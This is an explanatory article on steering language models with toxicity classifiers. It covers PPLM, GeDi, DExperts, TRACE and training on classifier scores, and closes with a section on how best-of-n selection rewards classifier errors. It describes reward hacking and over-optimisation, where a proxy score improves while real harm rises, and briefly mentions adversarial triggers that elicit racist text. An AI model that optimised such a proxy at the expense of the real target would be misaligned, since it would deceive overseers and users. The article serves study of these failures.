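# Steering text generation with a trained classifier: how classifier errors and the gap between score and harm limit it

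## What it means to steer a language model with a classifier

Classifier-guided steering uses a second model, a classifier, to control the text that a language model generates. The classifier, which some papers call a discriminator, estimates whether a text has some attribute, such as toxicity or positive sentiment. During generation, these estimates are used to push the language model towards text that the classifier rates well. A common use is detoxification, which means lowering the toxicity of a language model's output.

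The alternative to steering is to retrain the language model. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, note that retraining needs extra data and infrastructure, and that developers may have to repeat it whenever the model or the safety goal changes. Steering can leave the model as it is and act only while the model produces text. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) places steering among the "decoding-time" methods, which act during the step that turns a model's probabilities into words.

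### How a language model writes

A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the program draws one of these words at random according to its probability, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next word. If it draws "all", the most likely next word is "the", with a probability of 0.77. The program repeats these steps until the text is long enough. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most English tokens correspond closely to words.

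The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

In the example, the chance that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Longer texts get their probabilities by the same multiplication, so a language model defines a probability distribution over entire texts. Steering changes that distribution. Because the probabilities must sum to one, any method that makes some texts more likely must make others less likely.

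The text a user supplies is called the prompt, and the text the model adds is called the continuation. The model picks each token by a random draw, so the same prompt can lead to a harmless continuation on one run and an insult on the next. This procedure does not take harm into account. The model learns its probabilities from very large collections of text, much of it from the web, and Saglam and Kalogerias note that such collections inevitably include hate speech and explicit material. If an insult often follows a certain phrase in that text, the model will tend to give the insult a high probability after that phrase.

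### How a classifier arrives at a score

A classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled, for instance comments marked toxic or not toxic. Vassar College's *Gradient Descent* (2025), a set of lecture slides, sets out one of the simplest kinds, logistic regression:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is a list of numbers describing the text, such as how often each word occurs, w holds one weight for each number, and b is a constant. The formula adds b to the weighted sum and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 to give the score. An invented toxicity classifier, for which lower scores are better, might have a weight of 3 for "idiot", a weight of −1 for "thanks" and b = −2. "You are an idiot" then gives a sum of 1 and a score of 0.73, while "Thanks for coming" gives a sum of −3 and a score of 0.05.

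Training adjusts the weights until the scores on the labelled examples are close to the labels, so "idiot" gets a large weight only because raters marked many comments containing it as toxic. An innocent word that happened to appear mostly in toxic comments could also get a positive weight. In current classifiers, a neural network computes the description x from the raw text, so the score can depend on word order and phrasing as well as vocabulary. The final step is much the same, and the classifier still relies on the labelled examples.

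### The Perspective API

The Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that closes on 31 December 2026, has long been the standard scorer in research on toxic text. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, it launched in 2017 to help publishers and platforms predict how other people in a conversation will perceive a comment. In keeping with that purpose, Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition covers manners and their effect on a conversation, but leaves out some harms, such as the spreading of stereotypes.

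The labels come from paid raters. ModsysML's *Google*, a page that reproduces notes from the service's documentation, puts the number at three to ten raters per comment, each of whom marks whether the comment is toxic. The label is the share who said yes: if six raters out of ten object, the comment enters training with a label of 0.6. A usual training objective for such labels is the cross-entropy loss, which for a label y and a score p is

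−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to p to zero gives p = y. If the label is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.6, so a classifier trained this way learns to predict the fraction of raters who would object. The documentation explains the scores the same way. A GitHub user quotes a passage from it in which "You are an idiot" may receive a score of 0.8, meaning that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic.

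Such a score reflects how certain it is that a text is toxic, not how bad the text is. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a text scoring 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scoring 0.5, but its toxicity is not necessarily more severe. A petty insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a vicious remark that half the raters miss.

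The service also calibrates its scores, which means rescaling the classifier's raw output so that about 70% of comments scored around 0.7 are toxic. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) relies on this when it treats the score as a probability. But calibration holds on average over a particular kind of text, in this case online comments. Gehman and colleagues describe a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. For a later version, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports 38 million labelled training records, drawn from the traffic the service receives and weighted heavily towards English. Neither paper describes training on the output of language models. Welbl and colleagues observe that applying a toxicity classifier to such output takes it outside both its training domain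 and its intended use.

The documentation that ModsysML reproduces also advises against fully automated moderation, because the models will always make some mistakes and people need a way to catch them. A steering method, however, uses the score while the text is still being generated, typically without a moderator to review it.

### Thresholds and the four possible outcomes

To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. The table shows the two ways a classifier can be right and the two ways it can be wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

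| Outcome | The text is | The classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | harmful | flags it | "You are an idiot." |
| False positive | harmless | flags it | "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." |
| True negative | harmless | passes it | "The library opens at nine on Saturdays." |
| False negative | harmful | passes it | "You speak so well for someone from that neighbourhood." |

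The festival sentence is Jigsaw's example. In its slides, which Data Council hosts, a naively trained model gives the sentence a toxicity score of 0.82. The library and neighbourhood sentences are invented. The last one contains no rude words, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary could easily miss it, although the person addressed would easily recognise the insult.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* explains this with a spam filter. A very high threshold rarely misfiles a legitimate email but lets more spam into the inbox. The right setting depends on which mistake is worse. The Perspective documentation suggests that a platform with few moderators might hold only comments scoring 0.9 or above for review, and it recommends that social scientists who study harassment try 0.7 or 0.9. Work on language models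 has mostly used 0.5, the point at which a text is more likely toxic than not. Gehman and colleagues adopted that value in 2020. Saglam and Kalogerias still use it, as does *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026).

A steering method can also use the score directly, without a threshold, and may then disfavour a harmless sentence even if the classifier would label it correctly. The Jigsaw slides report a score of 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam". With a threshold of 0.5, this is a true negative, and a moderation system would publish the sentence. A steering method that prefers lower scores would still favour an equally probable sentence with a score of 0.05.

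### The RealToxicityPrompts benchmark

Researchers needed a common set of prompts and a common way of counting toxic outputs to compare detoxification methods. Gehman and colleagues supplied both in RealToxicityPrompts. They took sentences from a large collection of English web pages linked from Reddit and scored each one with the Perspective API. A random sample would have contained few toxic sentences, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, from 0–0.25 up to 0.75–1, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. After some filtering, the set holds 99,016 prompts with an average length of about twelve tokens. Of these, 21,744 count as toxic. The other 77,272 test whether a model produces toxic text after an opening that the API rates as non-toxic.

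For each prompt the language model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Gehman and colleagues draw the tokens by nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 0.9. In the "So long and thanks for" example this would keep "all", "the" and "your", which add up to 0.92, and drop "that". The Perspective API then scores every continuation, and the benchmark reports two figures:

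- Expected maximum toxicity: take the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, then average these maxima over all prompts.
- Toxicity probability: the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

Both figures describe a model's worst output, not its typical output. If each continuation independently had a 3% chance of reaching 0.5, the chance that at least one of 25 did so would be 1 − 0.97²⁵, or about 53%. A model can therefore have a toxicity probability above one half while 97% of what it writes stays below the threshold. Measuring the worst output makes sense for a product that answers millions of requests, where rare failures are certain to happen. Both figures also depend on the number of continuations. Saglam and Kalogerias draw three per prompt, which would lower the toxicity probability in this example to about 9%, so results from the two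 set-ups are not comparable.

### Proxy and target

Both benchmark figures and the steering signal consist entirely of classifier scores. The score is a proxy for the target, which is harm as people judge it. A computer can calculate the score easily, and a method can optimise it. Welbl and colleagues argue that human judgement has to define whether a reduction in toxicity is a benefit, because what matters in the end is how language models affect people.

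Several steps separate a classifier's score from harm. Jigsaw chose a definition that covers part of what people mean by harm. A few raters applied it to each comment, and they did not always agree. A classifier then learned to predict their votes on comments, and a steering method applies that classifier to machine-written text. Each step can lose information, and a low score means only that the text does not resemble what those raters objected to.

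Steering on such a score can fail in two ways. Harmful text that the classifier misses isn't suppressed, and it may become more common because the probability removed from high-scoring text shifts to other text. Harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags becomes rarer, especially text that mentions the groups most often targeted by abuse. In comment moderation, people can notice both errors, since readers can report an insult that slipped through and the author of a wrongly blocked comment can complain. A steered model just writes about the film festival less often, so there is no blocked sentence for anyone to find.

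## How the classifier's score enters generation

### Bayes' rule

Most steering methods start from Bayes' rule, which shows how to combine the language model with the classifier. For a text x and an attribute a, such as "not toxic", it reads

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of all the products turns them into probabilities. The left side is the distribution a developer wants, which is the language model's distribution over texts that have the attribute. The language model supplies p(x) and the classifier supplies p(a | x). When the attribute is "not toxic", p(a | x) is one minus the toxicity score, so a low toxicity score gives a high p(a | x). *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used the rule to pair a large existing model with a very small classifier, without retraining the large one.

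Suppose a language model can continue a prompt in only three ways: a remark about the weather with probability 0.5, an announcement of a gay film festival with probability 0.3, and an insult with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the classifier's score for that text, then divides the products by their sum. A perfect classifier would score both harmless texts 1 and the insult 0, which would remove the insult and raise the festival announcement to 0.375. Suppose instead that an imperfect classifier scores the weather remark 0.95, the festival announcement 0.50 and the insult 0.10. The products are 0.475, 0.15 and 0.02, so the new probabilities are 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03. The imperfect classifier nearly removes the insult, but it also lowers the festival announcement from 0.3 to 0.23 when it should have raised it.

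If the classifier gives c(x) where the correct value is t(x), the rule passes this error on unchanged, so the steered probability of x is off by the factor c(x)/t(x), apart from a constant that is the same for every text. A classifier that halved every value would do no damage, because the constant cancels the error. Errors do damage when they affect some texts more than others, as when a classifier has learned to associate a harmless word with abuse.

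Many methods strengthen the steering by raising the classifier's term to a power w:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)^w

At w = 0 the classifier has no influence, and at w = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. At w = 10 the formula raises p(a | x) to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges, each approving with that probability, all had to approve the text. But all ten factors come from the same classifier, so any error in its value is repeated in each of them.

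### Applying the rule word by word

A language model writes one token at a time, so the program has to apply the rule at each step:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(a | text so far + next token)

The last factor is hard to obtain because an ordinary classifier scores finished texts, and here the text is unfinished. The correct value is the average of the classifier's scores over all possible endings, weighted by their probability. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls this the expected attribute probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ endings, so no program can compute the average directly. The methods that steer during writing differ mainly in how they approximate it.

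A small example shows how much the exponent matters. Suppose the text so far is "The festival celebrates" and the language model rates "local" and "gay" as equally likely next words. The classifier gives "not toxic" a value of 0.95 after "local" and, wrongly, 0.50 after "gay". The odds of "gay" against "local" are then (0.50/0.95)^w:

- At w = 1 the odds are 0.53, so the model writes "gay" about half as often as "local".
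- At w = 10 they are about 0.0016, or one in 600.
- At w = 30 they are about 4 in a billion, and the word has in effect left the vocabulary at this point.

Moderators using a cut-off of 0.5 would call this a borderline case, but steering at w = 30 effectively bans the word. Steering also amplifies small errors in the other direction. If a third word would lead to a veiled insult and the classifier rates it at 0.97, it becomes 1.9 times as likely as "local" at w = 30, although the two scores differ by only 0.02.

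Researchers do use exponents of this size. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) sets w to 30, partly because weak steering may achieve very little. Dathathri and colleagues tried the plain rule at w = 1 as a baseline for sentiment control. Human annotators found the intended sentiment in 18.9% of the samples, against 19.3% for the unsteered model in a separate comparison.

### PPLM: changing the model's hidden states

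The system that Dathathri and colleagues proposed instead is the Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM. They built it on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in a version with 345 million parameters. GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of neural network that stores lists of numbers for each token it has processed and uses them to predict later tokens. These stored numbers are part of the model's hidden states. PPLM leaves the model's weights alone and changes the stored numbers, written H, before each new token:

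1. The language model processes the text so far, and the classifier estimates p(a | x) from the resulting hidden states.
2. The program computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to H raises log p(a | x) fastest.
3. It moves H a short way in that direction and repeats the first two steps, usually between three and ten times in all.
4. The language model recomputes its probabilities from the changed H, and the program draws the next token.

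With ΔH for the total change to H so far and g for the gradient, each move is

ΔH ← ΔH + η × g / ‖g‖^γ

Here η is the step size, ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, and γ controls how much the formula evens out differences in gradient length. The step size and the number of repetitions set the steering strength. Dathathri and colleagues used ten repetitions with a step size of 0.02 for detoxification. In a test on the science topic, a step size of 0.1 made the model write "experiment" over and over. PPLM also pulls the output back towards the original model's predictions, to keep the updates from raising the classifier's score without giving the text the intended attribute.

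The classifier's input is the average of the language model's hidden states over the text, including an estimate for the next token, rather than the words themselves. Because these states already encode most of the information the classifier needs, a single layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute is enough. For topics, PPLM can replace the trained classifier with a list of words such as "atom" and "laboratory" and use their combined probability as the score.

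Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient updates and a simpler alternative that generates ten samples and keeps those with the best scores. Annotators compared pairs of samples for topic and sentiment and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Variant | On topic (human) | Intended sentiment (human) | Intended sentiment (separate classifier) | Fluency in the sentiment test (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
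| Unsteered GPT-2 | 11.1% | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Ranking ten samples | 15.8% | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Gradient updates | 46.9% | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

The updates clearly worked, but in the sentiment test they reduced fluency when used alone. The separate classifier's results showed the same overall pattern, with smaller gaps between variants. Its success rates were also higher than the annotators' for every variant, but the annotators could answer "neither" for a pair, so the two columns do not measure quite the same thing.

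To test detoxification, four volunteers labelled continuations of single-word prompts. The share they called toxic fell from 10% to 6% for "Asians" and from 12% to 4% for "Jews", but rose from 8% to 10% for "Blacks". On adversarial triggers, which are strings an attacker has optimised to make GPT-2 produce racist text, the share fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. Dathathri and colleagues report that the drop on the triggers is statistically significant. The result for the ordinary prompts, which are closer to normal use, is much less certain.

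PPLM is also slow, because every token requires several forward and backward passes through the model. When Krause and colleagues applied it to GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it took 3.1 seconds per token, compared with 0.06 seconds for the unsteered model.

### GeDi: scoring every candidate word at once

Running an ordinary classifier on each possible next token would also be slow, since it means one run per word in the vocabulary. GeDi avoids this with a second language model that predicts text given a label. Krause and colleagues trained a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on comments from a Jigsaw competition, with the label "toxic" or "non-toxic" attached to each. Such a model is called class-conditional. Running it twice on the text so far, once under each label, gives two probabilities for every candidate token. A second use of Bayes' rule then converts them into classifier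 scores. If the two labels are equally common,

p(non-toxic | x) = p(x | non-toxic) / [p(x | non-toxic) + p(x | toxic)]

Suppose the guide gives "idiot", as the first word of a text, a probability of 0.0005 under "non-toxic" and 0.02 under "toxic". Its score is then 0.0005/0.0205, or about 0.02. The same two runs provide scores for all the other candidate words, and Krause and colleagues estimate that this takes about ten thousand times less computation than running a classifier on each one. Comparing the two labels also cancels the effect of anything common to both. A guide trained on film reviews gives "cinematic" a high probability under both "positive" and "negative", so the word gains no advantage and the steered text does not drift towards film reviews.

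At every step, GeDi's classifier scores the unfinished text with each candidate token added. The exponent w = 30 and a filter together set the strength of the steering. The filter keeps every token that scores above 0.8, and also keeps the best-scoring tokens until their combined probability under the steered distribution reaches 0.2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.

Krause and colleagues adjust the scores for length, because the evidence for one label over the other accumulates as a text grows. They raise each p(x | label) to the power α/t, where t is the number of tokens so far and α is a scale factor learned during the guide's training. This makes the penalty in the festival example much weaker. Suppose the scores before the adjustment are 0.95 for "local" and 0.50 for "gay", α = 1, and the two words are candidates for the tenth token. The odds of 19 to 1 behind the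 score of 0.95 shrink to 19^(1/10), or about 1.34 to 1, which gives a score of 0.573. The score of 0.50 doesn't change. At w = 30, the odds of "gay" against "local" are now (0.50/0.573)³⁰, or about 0.017, instead of 4 in a billion. For the twentieth token, they are about 0.12.

The adjustment offers less protection than these figures suggest. A guide that learned α = 10 would cancel it at the tenth token. The adjustment also gives no protection when the classifier's adjusted scores are 0.95 and 0.50, since the exponent then applies in full. The filter matters even more. In the two-word example, "local" alone holds more than 0.2 of the probability and "gay" scores below 0.8, so the filter deletes "gay" whatever the odds. Krause and colleagues also always took the most likely remaining token instead of sampling, so a word that ranks second is never chosen.

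One version of the toxicity guide produced texts that sometimes broke off in mid-sentence. Krause and colleagues suspect that the guide could not confidently rate a text as non-toxic until the text had ended, so ending early improved the score. They fixed this by adding a bias of 2 in favour of "non-toxic", which corresponds to a starting probability of 0.88 that a text is non-toxic if the other label's bias is zero. They also raised the filter's threshold from 0.8 to 0.97. With this bias, the odds in the festival example improve from 0.017 to about 0.40, but the filter still removes "gay".

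GeDi did well in human evaluations. Annotators rated 100 samples per model for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 3, and the average fell from 1.45 for plain GPT2-XL to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how Krause and colleagues had trained the guide. Language quality did not decline. For sentiment, they prompted the models with the openings of 50 book chapters and used a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive). Unsteered text averaged 3.18. Steering toward positive text raised the average to 3.65 with GeDi and 3.53 with PPLM, while steering toward negative text lowered it to 1.98 and 2.62, respectively. GeDi took only 0.095 seconds per token.

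These ratings come from people, so they measure harm rather than the classifier's score, but they cover only text that the steered model wrote.

### FUDGE and DExperts

According to Weng and colleagues, *FUDGE* (2021) uses a classifier that predicts from the beginning of a text whether the whole will have the attribute. To train such a classifier, one can cut each labelled text after every token and give each resulting beginning the label of the whole. If "You are an idiot" is labelled toxic, so are "You", "You are" and "You are an". Many harmless comments also begin with "You are", so the classifier learns how often a text with that beginning turns out toxic.

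This comes close to the expected attribute probability, except that the classifier learns how the people in the training data finished their texts, and the language model may finish them differently. An opening that often led to abuse in the comments gets a poor score before anything abusive has appeared. During generation, the program runs the classifier on the text so far with each candidate token added, then multiplies the classifier's score by the language model's probability for that token. An exponent can set the strength of the steering.

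DExperts, also from 2021, has no separate classifier. It combines the main model with two smaller language models. One, the expert, has learned from text with the desired attribute, and the other, the anti-expert, from text without it. At each step DExperts multiplies the main model's probability for a token by a ratio:

p_w(token) ∝ p(token) × [p_expert(token) / p_anti-expert(token)]^w

By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the odds that the text has the attribute once the token is added. The two models together therefore act as a classifier of unfinished text at every step, much as in GeDi. But GeDi uses a probability, which cannot exceed 1, while odds have no upper limit. In the festival example, a score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and a score of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1. Under DExperts, the odds of "gay" against "local" are therefore 1/19, or 0.05, at w = 1, and 0.003 at w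 = 2. At w = 1, the same misjudgement leaves "gay" with a tenth of the odds it would have under the plain rule, so exponents from different methods are not comparable.

### Filtering and choosing among finished texts

A developer can also apply the classifier only after the language model has finished writing. This avoids the problem of scoring fragments, and the classifier can be of any kind, including a commercial service that returns only a score.

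In rejection filtering, the program discards a text that scores badly and generates another. If it kept each text with probability p(a | x), the chance of generating x and keeping it would be p(x) × p(a | x), so the kept texts would follow Bayes' rule exactly. Developers usually set a threshold score instead, which determines how strongly the classifier steers the output. A stricter threshold requires more generation. If one text in fifty passes, the program has to generate fifty on average for each one it delivers.

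In best-of-n, the program generates n texts, scores each once and keeps the one with the best score. The number n sets the strength of the steering. No text is ruled out in advance, because even a poor one is kept if the others score worse. As n grows, the choice depends more on the classifier's ranking and therefore on its mistakes.

Best-of-n can choose only from what the language model writes. This probably explains why ranking helped much more with sentiment than with topic in the PPLM experiments. Negative text is common in GPT-2's output, as Dathathri and colleagues point out, while text about a particular topic is rare. Classifier errors also seem to have limited the gain from ranking. In the negative half of the sentiment test, annotators judged 34.8% of the unsteered samples to be negative. If each of ten samples independently had that chance of being negative, about 99% of batches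 would contain at least one negative sample. This is an upper estimate, since the chance varies between prompts. Yet the sample chosen by ranking counted as negative in only 54.8% of cases. In many batches, the classifier seems to have scored another sample higher than a negative one.

### Training on the score

Developers can also use the score to update the language model's weights. The classifier then runs only during training, usually on complete texts.

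In reinforcement learning, the model writes texts, the classifier's score serves as a reward, and training makes high-reward texts more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With r(x) for the reward, p for the original model and π for the model in training, the training maximises

average of r(x) over texts from π − β × KL(π ‖ p)

where KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from p, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution is

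π*(x) = p(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

with Z as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The reason is that the quantity above equals β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are equal.

If the reward is log p(a | x), then exp(r(x)/β) is p(a | x)^(1/β), and the solution is Bayes' rule with w = 1/β. Training with β = 1/30 therefore has the same target distribution as steering whole texts with an exponent of 30, so classifier errors affect both targets in the same way. Using the score itself as the reward, without the logarithm, changes the odds but still favors higher-scoring texts. If two texts are equally likely before training and score 0.95 and 0.50, then with β = 0.1 the odds of the lower-scoring text against the higher-scoring one become exp(−4.5), or about 0.01. Real training stops before it reaches the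 optimal solution, so the number of training steps also affects the steering strength.

Weng and colleagues list several variants, including PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a reward model in this way. Quark trains the model on its own texts, each labeled with its reward level, and then prompts it with the label for the highest level. DPO trains on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other, and needs no separate reward model. With PPLM or GeDi, by contrast, the user can adjust the steering strength for each request.

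A simpler option is to train the language model in the ordinary way on texts that the classifier rates well. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, did this to speed up PPLM for chatbots. They used PPLM to generate replies with attributes such as "positive" or "about sport", ten at a time, and kept the one the classifier rated best. They then trained adapters, small add-on modules for the language model, on these replies.

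The adapters scored higher than PPLM, the system that produced their training data. The steering classifier found the intended attribute in 96.5% of the adapters' replies and 73.3% of PPLM's, while classifiers trained on other data found it in 70.0% and 49.5%. Part of the 26-point gap between the adapters' two scores arises because every system in the test used the steering classifier to choose its best reply out of ten. Even so, more than a quarter of the adapters' replies that satisfied the steering classifier may lack the attribute according to the other classifiers. Once such errors are in the adapter's weights, changing a threshold no longer removes them.

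### Looking ahead with a simpler model

TRACE, a recent method by Weng and colleagues, returns to the expected attribute probability. It replaces the language model with a simpler one, a hidden Markov model, only when looking ahead. In a hidden Markov model, the text moves through a series of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token depends only on the current state. Weng and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the language model on ten million sampled texts.

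They also simplified the classifier. It gives each token in the vocabulary a fixed weight v between 0 and 1, and the score of a text is the product of its weights. With both simplifications in place, a program can average over all possible endings exactly by working backwards from the last position. If E_t(z) is the expected product of the weights still to come when the text is in state z at position t, then

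E_t(z) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) × [Σ_x p(x | z′) × v(x)] × E_t+1(z′)

where z′ runs over the possible next states and x over the tokens, and E is 1 at the end of the text.

In an invented model with two states, "calm" and "heated", the average token weight is 1 in the calm state and 0.8 in the heated one. A calm text stays calm with probability 0.9, and a heated text stays heated with probability 0.7. One token before the end, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 from the calm state and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 from the heated one. Two tokens before the end, the values are 0.95 and 0.78. TRACE would therefore lower the probability of a word that makes the heated state likely, even if the word itself is harmless. TRACE computes such values once and reuses them for every text, so steering adds only about 10% to the generation time.

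TRACE controls strength by multiplying the log-odds of the classifier's score, and Weng and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to 1.8. In the festival example, this has a much weaker effect than an exponent of 30. A multiplier of 1.8 raises the score of 0.95 to 0.995 and leaves the score of 0.50 unchanged, so the odds of "gay" against "local" go from 0.53 to 0.50. But scores well below one half fall sharply, for example from 0.20 to 0.08.

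Exact lookahead requires a crude classifier, one that gives each word the same weight in every context. The word "gay" therefore draws the same penalty in a festival announcement as in an insult. Weng and colleagues confirm that neural classifiers predict toxicity scores clearly better than theirs does.

Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues improved the lookahead model in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2026). They found that a standard hidden Markov model's predictions hardly depend on the preceding text. For example, it predicts almost the same next words after "they fired the coach after just one" and "they fired the employee after just one". Their method, LTLA, uses the language model's hidden state to choose the starting point for the lookahead, then proceeds as TRACE does. It adds 14% to the generation time.

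Both papers tested GPT-2 Large on RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives the two benchmark figures and the perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model. Very high perplexity suggests garbled text.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 0.254 | 25.6 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
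| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| FUDGE | 0.302 | 0.371 | 13.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 0.044 | 14.3 |
| DPO | 0.180 | 0.026 | 21.6 |
| TRACE | 0.163 | 0.016 | 29.8 |
| LTLA | 0.152 | 0.015 | 29.8 |

Weng and colleagues took most of the older rows from earlier papers, so comparisons with them are risky. PPLM appears to double the unsteered model's toxicity probability, but a difference between test runs is a more likely explanation than a method that increases toxicity that much. The DPO, TRACE and LTLA rows are more recent and easier to compare with the unsteered model. LTLA's advantage over TRACE is small. Unusually low perplexity is not a strength, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Weng and colleagues found that DPO's output was markedly less varied than the original model's, while TRACE kept almost all of the variety.

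The toxicity figures for TRACE and LTLA also favour these methods, because their token weights come from training on Perspective scores and the Perspective API then scored the results. The toxicity figures therefore mainly measure how well each method optimises its own proxy. Weng and colleagues also had a GPT-4 model rate texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The average non-toxicity rating rose from 4.39 without steering to 4.69 with TRACE. This supports a real improvement, though the GPT-4 model is another automatic scorer and the unsteered texts had little room to improve.

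## Why choosing the best-scoring text selects the classifier's mistakes

### The winner's curse

Best-of-n generates n texts and keeps the one with the best score. A text can win because it is good or because the classifier overrates it, and most win partly for both reasons. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to an auction where each bidder estimates what an item is worth and the highest bid wins. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

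The effect is easy to calculate when the errors are random. Suppose that a text's score is its true quality plus an independent error, that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that higher is better. The highest-scoring of ten texts then scores about 2.2 above average, and the highest-scoring of a hundred about 3.5. Only half of this advantage is true quality, about 1.1 with ten texts and 1.8 with a hundred.

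Random errors of this kind make the winner look better than it is, but drawing more texts still improves its quality. Errors do serious damage when they follow a pattern and give a particular kind of harmful text the best scores.

### Measuring the pressure

Researchers usually measure how hard a method pushes on the score by the KL divergence between the steered and the original model. For best-of-n there is a simple formula. Rank everything the model could write by score, and let u be the share of texts that rank below a given one. If that text is among the n, it wins when the other n − 1 all rank below it, which has probability uⁿ⁻¹. Since any of the n draws could produce the text, best-of-n multiplies its original probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen texts:

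KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 3.6 nats for n = 100 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

Best-of-n can also make harmless text much rarer when the classifier underrates it. Selection multiplies a text's probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the top-ranked text becomes n times as likely, while a text in the exact middle of the ranking becomes about 50 times rarer at n = 10 and 670,000 times rarer at n = 25. Best-of-n almost never chooses that middle text, even though its score may be far from the toxicity threshold.

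*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper limit on the KL divergence. If a model can produce just two outputs, each with probability one half, best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every text is so improbable that the n samples rarely include it twice, and no two texts have the same score.

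### A classifier that is right 99% of the time

Suppose that 90% of a model's outputs are harmless, 9% are openly abusive and 1% are subtly harmful. The classifier gives the abusive texts bad scores, but it gives the subtly harmful ones the best scores of all. Best-of-n then chooses a subtly harmful text whenever there is at least one among the n, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It chooses an abusive text only if all n are abusive, which has probability 0.09ⁿ. The chosen text is therefore harmful with probability

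1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The table compares this with a second version of the example, in which the subtly harmful texts score the same as the harmless ones and best-of-n breaks ties at random.

| n | KL formula (nats) | Share the classifier flags | Harmful, if subtle harm scores best | Harmful, if subtle harm ties with harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 1.9% |
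| 11 | 1.49 | almost 0 | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| 25 | 2.26 | almost 0 | 22% | 1.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | almost 0 | 63% | 1.1% |

In the first version, drawing a second sample removes most of the open abuse, and harm drops sharply. After that, almost no open abuse is left to remove, and each further sample is another chance to draw a subtly harmful text. From n = 11 onwards, the steered model does more harm than the unsteered one. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps improving while the target gets worse.

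Ordinary tests would not reveal the problem. With a suitable threshold, this classifier labels 99% of the model's outputs correctly and never flags a harmless one. A benchmark that used the same classifier would report almost complete success at n = 100, even though nearly two thirds of the chosen texts would be harmful.

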